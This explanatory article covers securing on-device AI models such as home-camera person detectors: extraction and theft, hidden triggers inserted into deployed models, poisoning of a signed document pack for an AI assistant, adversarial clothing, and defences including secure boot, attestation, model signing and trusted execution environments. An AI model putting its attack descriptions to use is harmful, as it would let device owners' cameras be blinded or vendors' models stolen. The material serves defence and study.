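# Secure boot and hardened runtimes for AI models on edge and IoT devices under the Cyber Resilience Act

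## How a model on a device can be altered or stolen

Edge AI means running an AI model on the device where the data arise, such as a camera, a car or a factory sensor, rather than in a data centre. The model consists of trained weights, the numbers a neural network has learned from examples, plus the configuration that software needs to use them. Running it locally gives faster answers and keeps recordings with the owner, but it also puts the model in the hands of people the manufacturer does not control. Checks at start-up, usually called secure boot, and isolation at run time protect the model on the device. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) sets legal security requirements for the products themselves.

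### The camera and its parts

A hypothetical connected home security camera alerts its owner when a person comes into view. When the camera powers on, its processor first runs the boot ROM, a small program that the chip maker fixed in the silicon and that nobody can rewrite. The boot ROM starts the boot manager, which prepares the hardware and starts the operating system, typically a cut-down Linux. The operating system then starts the inference runtime, the software that loads the model file and computes the model's outputs. The runtime sends the heavy arithmetic to a neural processing unit (NPU), an accelerator on the same chip. *What is a neural network*, documentation from OpenMV, a maker of small programmable cameras, explains that cheap hardware can do all this because eight-bit weights take a quarter of the storage of 32-bit ones and an NPU runs hundreds of operations at once, while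 an ordinary processor runs them one at a time.

Tracey, Schulz and colleagues (2024) reverse-engineered the software of several Wyze home cameras for the security company HiddenLayer in *AI'll Be Watching You*. The person-detection model sat inside a software library, and two plain-text settings files held the class labels and confidence thresholds. One version of the runtime required a dedicated accelerator. The camera downloaded these files from the vendor's servers into a temporary directory, separately from the main firmware image.

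### From the vendor to the alert

An attacker inside the vendor's process for training, packaging and releasing a model can send an altered version to every customer with the vendor's approval attached, and a device that checks for approval will accept it. A model can also be taken at the download stage. Tracey and colleagues obtained the AI files for two camera models from the vendor's servers using product details that anyone can look up.

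A model stored on a device is a file that is easy to copy. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review, describes a study that extracted 16,500 models from more than 200,000 Android apps. Encryption has given only limited protection. Sun and colleagues, cited in *NeuroDeX* (2025), found that 41% of machine-learning apps left their models unprotected, and that an attacker could still extract 66% of the protected ones. A thief can use a stolen model without understanding its file format. DeMistify, a tool also covered in the systematic review, ran the models from 1,250 of 1,511 mobile apps by reusing the apps' own code.

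Those figures are for phone apps, which anyone can unpack on a laptop, so they probably overstate how easy a camera is to attack, though perhaps not by much. Folkesson (2026), in *Rooting a VMC2040 security camera part 2*, found no way in over the network or the serial port, but read the firmware off the flash chip.

Some vendors compile the model into machine code, which hides its structure from a casual reader. In *NeuroScope*, Wu, Zou and colleagues reverse engineer such compiled networks on edge devices and point out that this enables theft and better-informed attacks. The review also reports that a tool named REOM converted 92.6% of 244 compiled phone models back into a form that researchers could analyse. Attacks that used the recovered internals succeeded 89.03% of the time, compared with 10.23% for attacks without them.

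An attacker who can write to a device's storage can alter the model as well as copy it. DeepPayload, a 2021 attack that Tsiatsikas and colleagues also cover, inserted a hidden trigger into deployed models without needing the training data. It worked on 54 of 116 real Android apps, and the altered models behaved normally until the trigger appeared.

To run, a model must be loaded into memory in usable form. Someone who controls the operating system can read or overwrite the weights there. They can also tamper with an input image before it reaches the model, without changing the model itself. One such attack injected code that changed image parameters during preprocessing. It compromised 81.56% of 320 apps and required no knowledge of their models.

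An accelerator adds another boundary that data must cross. *NeuroPlug* (2024) describes a system in which commands reach the NPU over a secure channel, but all data between the processor and the NPU pass through main memory. That traffic would need its own protection even if the processor were secured. Timing can also leak information about a model. Researchers recovered network architectures with 97.2% accuracy from execution profiles of a phone's graphics processor, after obscuring the names of the operations. The architecture does not include the weights, but knowing it is a useful start towards copying them.

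The final output is a set of boxes, labels and scores, and settings determine which of them trigger alerts. The Wyze cameras alerted the owner only when the score for a person exceeded 0.5. With full control of the device, Tracey and colleagues edited the settings so that detections disappeared or a person was labeled as a package, without having to change any weights. The researchers told SC Media (2024) that their work was too impractical to threaten camera owners, which seems fair for ordinary burglars, but it still clearly shows that protecting a model includes protecting its configuration.

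### The cryptographic tools

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short value of fixed length, the hash. Changing a single bit of the file changes the hash, and with a secure function nobody can feasibly construct another file with the same hash. The camera can compare the hash of its model with a stored value. But anyone can compute a hash, so an attacker who can replace both the model and the stored value can get an altered model past the check.

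A digital signature solves that problem with a pair of keys. The vendor signs the hash with a private key that never leaves the vendor, and the camera verifies the signature with the matching public key. The public key must be protected against replacement, but it doesn't need to be secret.

A message authentication code (MAC) serves a similar purpose but uses one secret key both to create and to check a short tag on the data. It takes less computation than a signature. But the camera has to hold the key, and anyone who extracts it can forge tags.

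An encryption key is a value used to scramble and unscramble data. Encryption keeps the model file secret, but does not by itself reliably show whether someone has altered it. The camera must also hold or fetch the decryption key to use the model, so the device still has a secret to hide, although it is now a small key rather than a large file.

All of these checks depend on a root of trust, which nothing else has checked. NIST's *roots of trust*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, describes highly reliable components that perform specific, critical security functions, or more simply a "starting point that is implicitly trusted". AKIT's *root of trust*, an Estonian glossary entry that uses wording from international standards, says such a component must always behave as expected because "its misbehavior cannot be detected". In the camera, the root of trust is the boot ROM, together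 with a public key, or the hash of one, that the manufacturer has locked into the chip.

### Five goals that do not imply one another

Hashes, signatures and encryption protect stored bits. A camera owner wants rather more than that. Oesch, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Secure AI at the Edge*, a paper of November 2026 from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, separate five goals:

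- Secrecy: outsiders do not obtain the model or its keys.
- Integrity: the model, its settings and its updates are the ones the vendor approved.
- Correct execution: the device really computes that model's answer, from input to output.
- Robustness: hostile inputs do not fool the model. Oesch and colleagues place the protection of training data under the same heading.
- Recovery: the vendor can contain a compromise and restore the rest of the fleet.

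They call the goals independent, and the published attacks bear them out.

An attacker can fool a model without reading its weights. In *Breaking TinyML*, Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026) did this to a person-detection model on three commercial microcontroller boards. They fed it 50,000 images, recorded each yes-or-no answer and trained substitute models on the results. The querying works out at half an hour on the fastest board and 2.2 hours on the slowest. The substitutes agreed with the original on roughly 80% of images, and images crafted to fool them cut the original's accuracy modestly, from 86.1% to 73.4%. The substitutes were less accurate than the original (about 70 to 72%, against 85.6%), so they would make poor replacements for it, but they had some use for developing attacks. Encrypting the model file would not have prevented this.

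Checking a model's integrity when it loads does not guarantee that it will run correctly afterwards. *TERMon* (2026), which proposes a hardware monitor for edge AI, considers an attacker who flips bits in the memory that holds the weights while the model goes on producing well-formed predictions. The signature on the stored file remains valid, and a camera running the altered model, for example, still returns bounding boxes and confidence scores.

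A model can run exactly as its makers intended and still be fooled by adversarial inputs, which are designed to make it fail. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, printed a computed pattern on a shirt and trousers and filmed two people turning in circles in them. The clothes hid the wearer from an undefended detector in 96.06% of images, and from each of nine defended versions in more than 64.84%. Newer detectors are also vulnerable. *AdvTiles* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2026) reports an average success rate of 86.2% across several detectors for a camouflage pattern that looks more natural. The designers needed a detector to optimise these patterns against, which is one reason an attacker might steal a model. Adversarial inputs make up about a third of the attack papers that Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed, but none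 of the 44 papers on on-device defences addresses them.

An attacker who opens one camera may be able to defeat the defences of others that run the same model. *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested existing defences on a small network. They gave some protection when the attacker knew only a similar model. Once the attacker had the internals of one device running the identical model, every defence failed except retraining the model with different settings, which is expensive to do for each device.

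Recovery from an attack depends on choices the vendor made long before it. evilsocket's *TP-Link Tapo C200* (2025), a security researcher's account of a popular home camera, reports that the firmware contained the private key protecting some of the camera's encrypted connections, and that every unit had the same key. NVD's *CVE-2025-1099* (2025), an entry in the US national vulnerability database, records a hard-coded private key in a sister model. Even if the firmware on every camera is authentic, one copy is enough to expose the key they all share. Replacing a camera with another of the same model doesn't help, because the new one has the same key. Separate keys would limit the damage but would not undo a theft, because a vendor can cut a device off from future updates and keys but cannot recall weights that have already left it, as Oesch and colleagues note.

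### Four kinds of attacker

Whether a protection works depends on who is attacking. Oesch and colleagues define four profiles, here applied to the camera.

| Profile | What the attacker can do | With the camera |
|---|---|---|
| A1, queries only | Choose inputs and observe the outputs that the device normally exposes | Walk past in different clothes and see which ones raise an alert |
| A2, software control | Control an application, driver or operating system outside the trusted boundary | Break in over the network and read the model from memory |
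| A3, device capture | Read storage, use debug interfaces, measure power or electromagnetic emissions, attempt limited fault injection | Buy one and open it |
| A4, laboratory access | Also strip the chip's packaging and probe its circuits | Take the chip to a specialist laboratory |

Oesch and colleagues warn that the attacker profiles, although numbered, are "not a strict hierarchy". Fault injection means disturbing a chip's power, clock or surroundings so that it makes an error useful to the attacker. Software alone can trigger some faults, so an A2 attacker sometimes has an ability associated with A3. Conversely, an attacker who holds the camera does not automatically control the protected part of its chip. The copying experiment of Huckelberry and colleagues also spans profiles, because the attacker learns only from queries, as in A1, but needs brief physical access to feed in images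 that bypass the lens.

Designers therefore have to specify the attacker they are defending against. *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* (2026) assumes an attacker who fully controls the ordinary operating system and wants to steal the model, but who could not interfere when the vendor first installed it. Oesch and colleagues add that a meaningful security claim states how many queries or measurements, how much time and equipment, and how many captured devices the attacker has. They treat theft of the vendor's signing keys as a separate scenario and assume that the surrounding network is secure. That last assumption is a large one, since by their account intruders reached 150,000 live customer cameras in 2021 at the company Verkada, which had neglected basics such as strong passwords.

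Engineers and lawmakers take four different approaches to protecting a model on a device. The first is verified boot, in which each component must pass a cryptographic check before the device starts it. The same check can extend to the model. The second is to run the model in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-protected area that the ordinary operating system cannot read or change. The third is to plan for attackers who buy a device and open it, and to try to ensure that one opened unit yields little that works against the others. The fourth, set out in the Cyber Resilience Act, is for the manufacturer to assess the product's risks and match the protection to them.

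## Checking the software and the model before they run

To run only approved software, the camera needs a way to identify what its vendor approved, but it does not need to recognise attacks. Anything else fails the check, whether it is known malware, new malware or a file corrupted by a worn-out flash chip. The check matters most at start-up, because each program that runs determines which one runs next. ETSI points out in *Cybersecurity requirements for boot managers* (2026), a draft European standard, that the boot manager runs before any operating system or security service is available. If someone has altered the boot manager, no software on the camera can detect the change.

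Start-up checks also shorten attacks. Suppose an intruder gets into the running camera through a bug in its web interface. If nothing the intruder writes to storage can pass the next check, switching the camera off and on again removes the intruder's code, although the bug remains.

The checks take little time. *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge* (Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, 2026) reports that verifying a signed bundle of reference documents for an offline AI assistant took about 4.5 milliseconds on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small single-board computer. A large model takes longer to hash, but person detectors for cameras tend to be small.

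### From power-on to the operating system

The boot ROM needs a public key to check the boot manager, but the chip maker sells the same chip to many customers and cannot build every customer's key into it. The chip therefore contains fuses, memory cells that the camera's manufacturer can write only once. NVIDIA's *Secure Boot*, the documentation for its Jetson edge AI boards, explains that a fuse bit can change from 0 to 1 but never back. Fuse space is scarce, so the manufacturer writes a hash of the public key instead of the key itself. On the Jetson boards, a 64-byte hash replaces a 384-byte RSA key.

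Start-up on the camera then goes as follows:

1. The boot ROM copies the boot manager, its signature and the vendor's public key from flash storage into memory.
2. It hashes the public key and compares the result with the fuses. An attacker can put a different key in flash storage, but that key will not produce the same hash.
3. It hashes the boot manager and uses the public key to verify the signature on that hash.
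4. If the signature is valid, the boot ROM hands control to the boot manager.
5. The boot manager checks the operating system in the same way before handing over in turn.

The Android Open Source Project's *Verified Boot* describes the same pattern on phones, where each stage verifies the next before handing over control. Different stages can use different keys. On the Jetson boards, verification based on the fuses ends with the boot manager, which then uses a separate set of keys under UEFI, the boot firmware standard also used on PCs. If a manufacturer burns the fuses but never sets up the UEFI keys, the boot manager is verified but will start an operating system without checking it.

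When a check fails, a verified boot system stops. According to ETSI, it may then reset, enter a restricted state or start a recovery mode. The recovery software has to pass the same checks, or an attacker could run unapproved code by making the normal start-up fail.

Leftover development features can undo all of this. Texas Instruments' *Secure Boot*, another chip maker's guide, lists steps a manufacturer must take to keep the chain intact, including removing the boot manager's ability to load settings from a text file, preventing it from falling back to other boot modes, turning off kernel debugging, and setting a root password or disabling the root account. A rushed product team could easily miss one of these steps, and an attacker would not need to break a signature to exploit the gap.

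### Checking at every boot or once at installation

A camera can verify its software every time it starts, or verify an update once before installing it and then rely on protected storage until the next update. ETSI accepts both methods, and a product may combine them. Checking only at installation makes start-up faster, which matters for a car's reversing camera because it must work moments after the driver turns the key. However, the security of this method depends on how well the storage is protected.

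Checking at every boot is the better choice for the home camera, which keeps its software on a separate flash chip. Folkesson extracted firmware from such a chip, and someone with the equipment to do that can often write to the chip too. A check at every boot would catch the change at the next start, whereas a check at installation would miss it. Checking at installation makes more sense for code in memory inside the processor chip.

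Even when a device checks its software at every boot, there is a short interval between the check and the moment the software runs. Suppose the boot manager reads the operating system from flash storage to check its hash, then reads it again to start it. An attacker who has wired a device between the flash chip and the processor can supply the approved version for the first reading and a different one for the second. This is called a time-of-check to time-of-use attack. The boot manager can prevent it by reading the software once into memory that outsiders cannot write to, then checking and running that same copy. The Android Open Source Project's *Use Verified Boot* describes a similar method for small partitions, which Android loads entirely into memory before hashing. The start-up check does not detect later changes to the copy in memory.

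### Recording what started

In measured boot, each stage hashes the next component, records the hash in protected storage and starts the component even if it is unapproved. Another party can then examine the record and decide what the device may do. This suits equipment that has to keep working in a degraded state, and helps with development and repair.

The record has to survive the arrival of malicious software that would like to erase it. Osborn and Challener (2013) explain how a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip common in PCs, achieves this. Software cannot write directly to the chip's measurement registers. It can only send a hash, which the chip combines with the existing value:

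new register = H(old register || H(component))

Here H is the hash function and || means joining two values end to end. If the register starts at zero, the camera's start-up produces this sequence:

- R1 = H(0 || H(boot manager))
- R2 = H(R1 || H(operating system))
- R3 = H(R2 || H(inference runtime))

If an attacker replaces the operating system, R2 and R3 both change, because the boot manager records the replacement's hash before the replacement runs. The malicious system can add further values to the register, but it would have to break the hash function to return the register to the expected R2 or R3. Measuring the same components in a different order also gives a different result. The first program is again the root of trust, so its measurements have to be accurate.

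Many small devices have no TPM. The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE) needs only a secret unique to each device and some simple cryptography. Google's *Open Profile for DICE* sets out one version in detail. The factory gives each chip a random secret of at least 256 bits. At power-on, the boot ROM mixes that secret with a hash describing the next program, passes the result to that program and blocks further access to the original secret. Each later stage repeats the step with the secret it received:

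next secret = KDF(current secret, H(code + configuration + authority + mode + hidden inputs))

KDF, a key derivation function, turns one secret and some other data into a new secret. The authority value is a hash of the public keys that verified boot accepts. The mode value distinguishes normal operation from debugging and recovery. The hidden inputs are optional values that stay out of the device's certificates, such as a number that changes when the device gets a new owner.

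With DICE, a camera with an altered boot manager still starts, because DICE does not compare the software with a stored value. However, the altered boot manager receives a different secret and cannot compute the original one, because it has no access to the previous stage's secret. Every key that later stages derive also differs.

The formula produces a secret that changes with every software update. This helps prove which version is running, but files encrypted with the secret would become unreadable after each update. Google's profile therefore also defines a sealing secret, which is derived without the code and configuration and stays the same across updates. The camera could use it to encrypt the stored model. A thief who copied the flash chip's contents to another camera could not read the model, because that camera has a different device secret. But since the sealing secret does not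 depend on the code, altered code could also receive it, so Google warns that sealing works well only together with verified boot.

### Releasing the model's key only to an approved camera

A measurement is more useful when someone outside the device can check it. *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (D'Onghia and Lioy, 2026) describes remote attestation, in which a verifier sends the device a nonce, a random number used only once. The device signs the nonce together with its measurements and returns the result, known as a quote. The nonce prevents a compromised device from reusing a quote it saved before the compromise. The verifier compares the measurements with its policy and sends a verdict to the relying party, the system that decides whether to trust the device. One server can be both the verifier and the relying party.

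The camera's vendor can use attestation to control access to the model. It ships the model encrypted and keeps the decryption key on a server. When the camera starts, it creates a temporary key pair and sends the server a quote that covers the server's nonce, the measurements and the temporary public key. The server checks the signature, confirms that the measurements match an approved release and that debugging is off, and then encrypts the model's key with the temporary public key. Only the camera that made the quote can decrypt the reply. If the quote left out the temporary key, an altered camera could forward the server's nonce to an unaltered one, submit that camera's quote and obtain the model's key.

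Under this arrangement, an altered camera may still start, but it cannot decrypt the model. The vendor can also stop releasing keys to a firmware version with a known vulnerability, without changing anything on the camera. However, the camera depends on the server, so if it restarts after a power cut without an internet connection, it cannot detect people. The camera could seal the key locally to avoid this, but the vendor would then lose much of its ability to withhold the key. The vendor must also maintain a list of correct measurements for every release it still supports.

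A quote reflects what the camera measured, which is mostly what it loaded at start-up. An intruder who breaks in later can leave those measurements unchanged. Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture, which D'Onghia and Lioy describe, can also measure files that programs open while the system is running, but it does not measure the contents of memory.

### Extending the check to the model

These checks usually don't cover the model. Under ETSI's definition, the boot manager's work ends when it hands control to the operating system or application. The documentation for U-Boot, a boot manager common in embedded devices, describes Android-style checks that cover the operating system's kernel and system partitions. Such checks would have missed the AI files that the Wyze cameras downloaded separately.

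The vendor can close the gap by signing the model too and having the inference runtime check the signature before loading it. Boot checks already protect the runtime and the public key it uses, provided both are on a verified partition. The vendor should sign a manifest, a list of everything that belongs together, with at least the following entries:

| Entry in the manifest | What an attacker could do without it |
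|---|---|
| Hash of the weights | Substitute altered weights |
| Hashes of labels, thresholds and preprocessing settings | Suppress alerts without touching the weights |
| Required runtime version and accelerator type | Pair an approved model with a runtime that has a known hole, or one that computes it wrongly |
| Version counter | Bring back an older approved model with a known weakness |
| Product identifier | Install a model that the vendor approved for a different product |
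| Signing key identifier and expiry date | Use a withdrawn key, or keep an outdated model in service |

A standard format covers part of this list. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a single signature over a manifest that gives the hash of every file in a model bundle, including weights and configuration. In June 2025 the section for custom fields, such as a version counter, was still awaiting support. A vendor could instead put the counter and the required runtime version in a small text file inside the bundle. The signature would protect the file, but the camera's software would have to read it and enforce its contents.

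NVIDIA already uses the format to sign every model it hosts in its NGC catalogue. The signature covers the files as NVIDIA published them, so a camera maker who compresses a model to fit an NPU changes the bytes and needs to sign the result again.

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis tested how much the extra fields matter. They worked with packs of documents for an AI assistant, but the update problem is much the same as for a model. Their basic checker verified the signature and the file hashes. It rejected three of nine attacks: a pack from an unknown signer, one with a modified passage and one whose search index came from a different build. It accepted the other six:

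- an older pack
- a reissue of the current pack
- an expired pack
- a pack for an incompatible version of the software
- a pack that someone had signed with a revoked key
- a pack signed with a revoked key whose manifest named the current one

A second checker, which also enforced the version counter, expiry date, compatibility and revocation, rejected all nine attacks. It took 4.55 milliseconds, compared with 4.53 for the basic one. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis chose the attacks and wrote the checker, and their company sells software in this area, so its perfect score is weaker evidence than the basic checker's six failures. Their account of a mistake they made is perhaps more persuasive. The first version of the stricter checker tried every trusted key on the signature but checked revocation only for the key named in the manifest. An attacker with a revoked key could get past it by naming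 a different key.

### A hash tree for a 1 GiB model

Hashing the whole model before loading it works well for a small model such as a person detector. If the model is too large to fit in memory at once, or has to start producing results quickly, a hash tree works better because it lets the device check each piece as it reads it.

Linux has a component that does this, named dm-verity, and the Linux kernel documentation's *dm-verity* sets one up on a storage area of exactly 1 GiB. The arithmetic for a model of that size is as follows:

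- Blocks of 4 KiB (4,096 bytes) divide the model into 262,144 data blocks.
- Each data block has a 32-byte hash, and 128 hashes fit into one 4 KiB block, so the bottom level of the tree needs 262,144 / 128 = 2,048 hash blocks.
- Hashing those 2,048 blocks gives another 2,048 hashes, which fill 16 blocks.
- The hashes of those 16 blocks fit into a single block at the top.

The tree therefore takes 2,048 + 16 + 1 = 2,065 hash blocks, about 8 MiB, or 0.8% of the model's size. The root hash is the hash of the top block, and the signed manifest needs only that value to cover the whole gigabyte.

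When the device reads a block of the model, it hashes the block and compares the result with the entry in the bottom level. It then hashes the bottom-level block containing that entry and compares the result with the entry above, and so on up to the root hash. This takes four hash calculations over 16 KiB of data in total, or fewer when the upper levels are already in memory. An attacker who changes a weight also has to change the hash at every level, up to the root hash, which the signature protects.

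A related feature, fs-verity, builds a hash tree for a single file. According to Linux documentation hosted by AlmaLinux, the file then becomes read-only and any attempt to read corrupted data from it fails. Per-file protection is convenient for a model that the vendor updates separately from the rest of the system. The runtime still has to compare the file's root hash with the one in the manifest, because an attacker who cannot edit the file may be able to replace it with another that has its own consistent tree. For models of many gigabytes, *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) proposes building hash trees in parallel on graphics processors.

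By default, dm-verity checks a block each time the device reads it from storage. A time-saving option checks each data block only the first time it is read. The Linux kernel documentation recommends this option for systems short of memory or processing power, as many cameras are, but warns that it detects only changes made while the system was off. The system may discard a block to free memory and read it again later, and if an attacker has altered the block in storage in the meantime, dm-verity will not detect the change.

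The manufacturer also has to decide what happens when a block fails its check while the device is running. Android restarts the phone at the first failure, then shows a warning and returns read errors for the damaged parts until the owner installs an update. Rejecting bad blocks protects a security camera from altered weights, but a single bad block could also stop it from detecting people. dm-verity can store error-correcting data to repair accidental damage, and it checks the repaired block against the hash tree before using it.

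### Old versions, failed updates and withdrawn keys

Every old release carries a valid signature, including releases with known vulnerabilities. According to the Android Open Source Project, an attacker with temporary control of a phone can install an older, more vulnerable version, restart into it and use its flaws to gain permanent control. The attacker can then turn off updates.

Rollback protection records the newest version number in storage that an attacker cannot alter undetected, and the device will not start anything older. U-Boot can keep these records in a replay-protected area of the flash chip, and software in a trusted execution environment manages that area. The model needs its own version record, because otherwise an attacker could leave the firmware up to date and restore an older model with a known weakness, perhaps a person detector that fails to detect anyone wearing a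 specially designed shirt.

A record that the camera updates too early can disable it. Many devices keep two complete copies of their software, so that they can return to the old one if the new one fails. The Android Open Source Project's *Boot Flow* warns that if the device has already recorded the new version number, rollback protection will reject the old copy as well. The device then has no version it can start. A safe model update on the camera follows this order:

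1. The camera downloads the new model, its settings and the manifest into the spare slot while the old model keeps working.
2. It checks the signature, hashes, version counter and required runtime version.
3. It switches to the new slot in a single step, so that a power cut leaves either the complete old version or the complete new one in use.
4. It runs the new model on a few stored images with known answers.
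5. If the answers are right, it marks the update as successful and only then raises the recorded version number.

If the test fails, the camera returns to the old slot. Until the last step, an attacker can still restore the previous version, but that risk is small compared with the risk of leaving a fleet of cameras unable to start. If a new model needs a new runtime, the two have to change together.

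A version counter does not detect that someone is blocking updates. A camera cut off from the vendor's server keeps running its current model, and nothing on the device shows that a newer one exists. Expiry dates would help, but as Feretzakis and Papaspyridis note, they depend on a clock the device can trust. They would also eventually stop a camera in a remote cabin from detecting people. For a home camera, warning the owner that the model has expired seems better than refusing to run it.

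Vendors sometimes have to withdraw a signing key, for example after a theft. A camera whose fuses hold the hash of a single key cannot switch to another. NVIDIA's Jetson Thor boards accept up to 16 keys. The manufacturer hashes each public key, hashes the 16 results together and burns the final hash into the fuses. Any of the keys can sign the boot software, and the manufacturer can later revoke any of the first 15. Because the final hash depends on all the keys, the manufacturer must generate every key it might need before burning the fuses, and should store the spares somewhere safer than the one in daily use. For keys held in updatable software, revocation often means sending out new firmware with a new public key, as D'Onghia and Lioy explain. A camera that has been offline since before the update was released will not have received it.

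### Signatures that resist quantum computers

The signature schemes in common use, RSA and elliptic-curve signatures, would fail against a sufficiently powerful quantum computer, which could work out a private key from the public one. Its owner could then sign boot software that every device with that key would accept. Nobody knows when such a machine will exist, but cameras and especially cars stay in use for many years, and a manufacturer cannot rewrite a boot ROM after the sale. D'Onghia and Lioy compare the possible replacements:

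| Scheme | Public key (bytes) | Signature (bytes) | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML-DSA | 1,312–2,592 | 2,420–4,627 | Open to side-channel attacks without careful implementation |
| FN-DSA | 897–1,793 | 666–1,280 | Needs floating-point hardware that cheap chips may lack |
| SLH-DSA | 32–64 | 7,856–49,856 | Slow, with very large signatures |
| XMSS and LMS | 32–64 | 2,500–12,000 | The signer must never use the same part of the private key twice |

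For comparison, a signature in Ed25519, the elliptic-curve scheme that Google's DICE profile recommends by default, takes 64 bytes. D'Onghia and Lioy prefer XMSS, LMS or SLH-DSA for start-up checks because their security rests only on hash functions, which cryptographers have studied for much longer than the mathematics behind ML-DSA and FN-DSA. XMSS and LMS require the signer to track which parts of the key have been used, but this drawback matters less here because the vendor does the signing and the camera only verifies signatures. An error in the vendor's record would still be serious.

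Hardware support for quantum-resistant signatures is patchy. NVIDIA's tools can generate XMSS keys for Jetson Thor, but its documentation lists XMSS as "currently not supported" on those boards. The three key types the boards do accept are all vulnerable to quantum attack. Google's profile permits ML-DSA, another quantum-resistant scheme.

Hash functions need less change. D'Onghia and Lioy recommend longer hashes for measured boot, such as SHA-384 or SHA-512. If a vendor also used 64-byte hashes for the 1 GiB model, each block of the tree would hold 64 hashes instead of 128. The tree would grow to 4,096 + 64 + 1 = 4,161 blocks, still only about 1.6% of the model's size.

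### Approved models that are faulty

A model with a valid signature may already have been bad when it was signed. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis added 150 false passages to a document pack and signed it with the genuine key, and both of their checkers accepted it. Before this, the AI assistant had answered all 30 targeted questions correctly. With the poisoned pack, it answered none correctly and gave the planted answer to 14. Further checks on its output caught only one of those 14.

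Documents are easier to check than weights because a person can read them. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis class full model weights as not open to human audit. A hidden trigger like DeepPayload's may pass both ordinary accuracy tests and the signature check if an attacker plants it before the vendor signs the release. Honest mistakes get through in the same way. For example, a detector trained mostly on daytime footage may miss people at night even though its signature is valid.

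Feretzakis and Papaspyridis conclude that the publisher has to make sure the content is trustworthy before signing it, by controlling where the material comes from and testing it against deliberate attacks. If these measures fail, strict enforcement leaves the owner worse off in one respect, because the camera will run the vendor's faulty model and reject anyone else's repair.

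## Running the model in an isolated part of the chip

A camera that has passed every start-up check still runs software with undiscovered bugs. Its web interface and Wi-Fi driver process untrusted data, and an attacker who exploits a bug in either can take over the operating system without changing any signed files. The attacker can then copy the model, which is already decrypted in memory. Sometimes the attacker is the device's owner. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out that people jailbreak mobile devices in presenting *TZ-LLM*, a design for protecting language models on phones.

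The main reason to isolate the model is to reduce the amount of code that must be trusted to protect it. On the chip that Wang and colleagues used, the NPU driver and the parts of Linux it depends on come to an estimated 60,000 lines, while the entire secure operating system in their prototype has 17,000. Both probably contain bugs, but a vendor has a far better chance of reviewing 17,000 lines than a whole Linux system, of which that driver is a small part. The trusted computing base is all the code whose failure would break the protection. If Linux is outside it, an intruder who takes over Linux can query the model but cannot read its weights.

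Isolation still requires verified boot. An attacker who could replace the isolating software at start-up would control the boundary, so all the designs below assume that verified boot has loaded the genuine version.

### Four kinds of protected area

Most phones and many cameras have processors designed by Arm, whose TrustZone feature divides a chip into two "worlds". Linux and ordinary applications run in the Normal World. A small operating system, such as the open-source OP-TEE, runs in the Secure World with a few trusted applications. A processor core works in one world at a time and switches between them by calling the secure monitor, the most privileged software on the chip.

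Three hardware controllers enforce the division. One blocks the Normal World from up to eight contiguous regions of memory, another blocks it from peripherals that belong to the Secure World, and the interrupt controller sends those peripherals' signals to the secure operating system. The protection works in only one direction. On the widespread Armv8-A generation of chips, privileged Secure World software can read everything in the Normal World, so a flaw in that software exposes the whole device.

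A virtualisation-based TEE runs the model in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, managed by a small program called a hypervisor. The processor translates each memory address twice. The operating system controls the first translation and the hypervisor controls the second, so the hypervisor can stop Linux from accessing the model's memory. *ASGARD*, a paper by Moon, Kim and colleagues presented in February 2025, describes Android's version, protected KVM (pKVM), in detail. Every page of memory has one owner: Linux, a protected virtual machine or the hypervisor. Linux still manages memory and can take a page back at any time, but the hypervisor wipes it first.

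Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), an extension for the newer Armv9-A generation, provides protected virtual machines called realms. It encrypts their memory and separates them from both Linux and the Secure World, so a bug in a vendor's secure operating system no longer exposes the model. Moon and colleagues wrote that no hardware with CCA was available yet. *From Pixels To Agents*, a June 2026 talk from Samsung Research (Ozkan and Jeong, 2026), still used an emulator to measure CCA's performance. It reported overheads of up to 10% for running a model, up to 90% for loading one and up to tenfold for passing messages. Placing the model in the realm's memory during system set-up removed 80% of the loading overhead, but only for a single model of known size. These figures are rough because an emulator is a poor guide to timing on a real chip.

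Microcontrollers, the very cheap chips in sensors and small appliances, have their own variant of TrustZone, called TrustZone-M. They lack the hardware for virtual memory, so they cannot run a hypervisor. Instead, the chip labels ranges of addresses as secure or non-secure, and the Normal World can call secure code only at designated entry points. *VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026), a design for such chips, warns that keys, updates and any added AI code all share the Secure World, where a bug in one can compromise the others.

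| Type | Where the model runs | Software that has to be sound |
|---|---|---|
| TrustZone | A trusted application in the Secure World | Secure monitor, secure operating system, the application itself |
| Virtualisation-based | A protected virtual machine | Hypervisor, secure monitor, privileged Secure World software, the virtual machine's own system |
| CCA | A realm | Secure monitor, the software that manages realms, the realm's own system |
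| TrustZone-M | Secure memory on a microcontroller | All code in the Secure World |

### Finding enough protected memory

The Secure World typically gets 10 to 32 MB of memory, fixed at start-up. Moon and colleagues give this range, as does *AttestLLM* (2025), a scheme for checking which language model a device is running. Moon and colleagues also tested an object detector, SSD-MobileNetV1, which used roughly 17 to 19 MB while running, so the camera's detector might fit on one chip and not on another. Language models are far too big. Llama-3-8B, with eight-bit weights, needs about 8 GB.

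Permanently reserving 8 GB would leave most phones with too little memory for other programs, but obtaining it on demand is slow. Wang and colleagues found that with Llama-3-8B, the user would wait an extra 11.6 seconds before the model began to process the question. Setting up the software took 2.3 seconds. Clearing a contiguous stretch of memory took up to 4.2 seconds because Linux had to move other programs' data. Decryption took 0.9 seconds, and reading the weights from flash storage took most of the remaining time.

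TZ-LLM hides much of this delay by doing the work in parallel. A language model uses its layers in a fixed order, so the software knows which weights it will need next:

1. Linux clears a stretch of memory next to the protected region and loads the next encrypted weights into it.
2. The secure operating system checks that the stretch really is adjacent and extends the protection over it.
3. The trusted application decrypts the weights in place.
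4. The NPU computes with those weights while the earlier steps continue for later layers.

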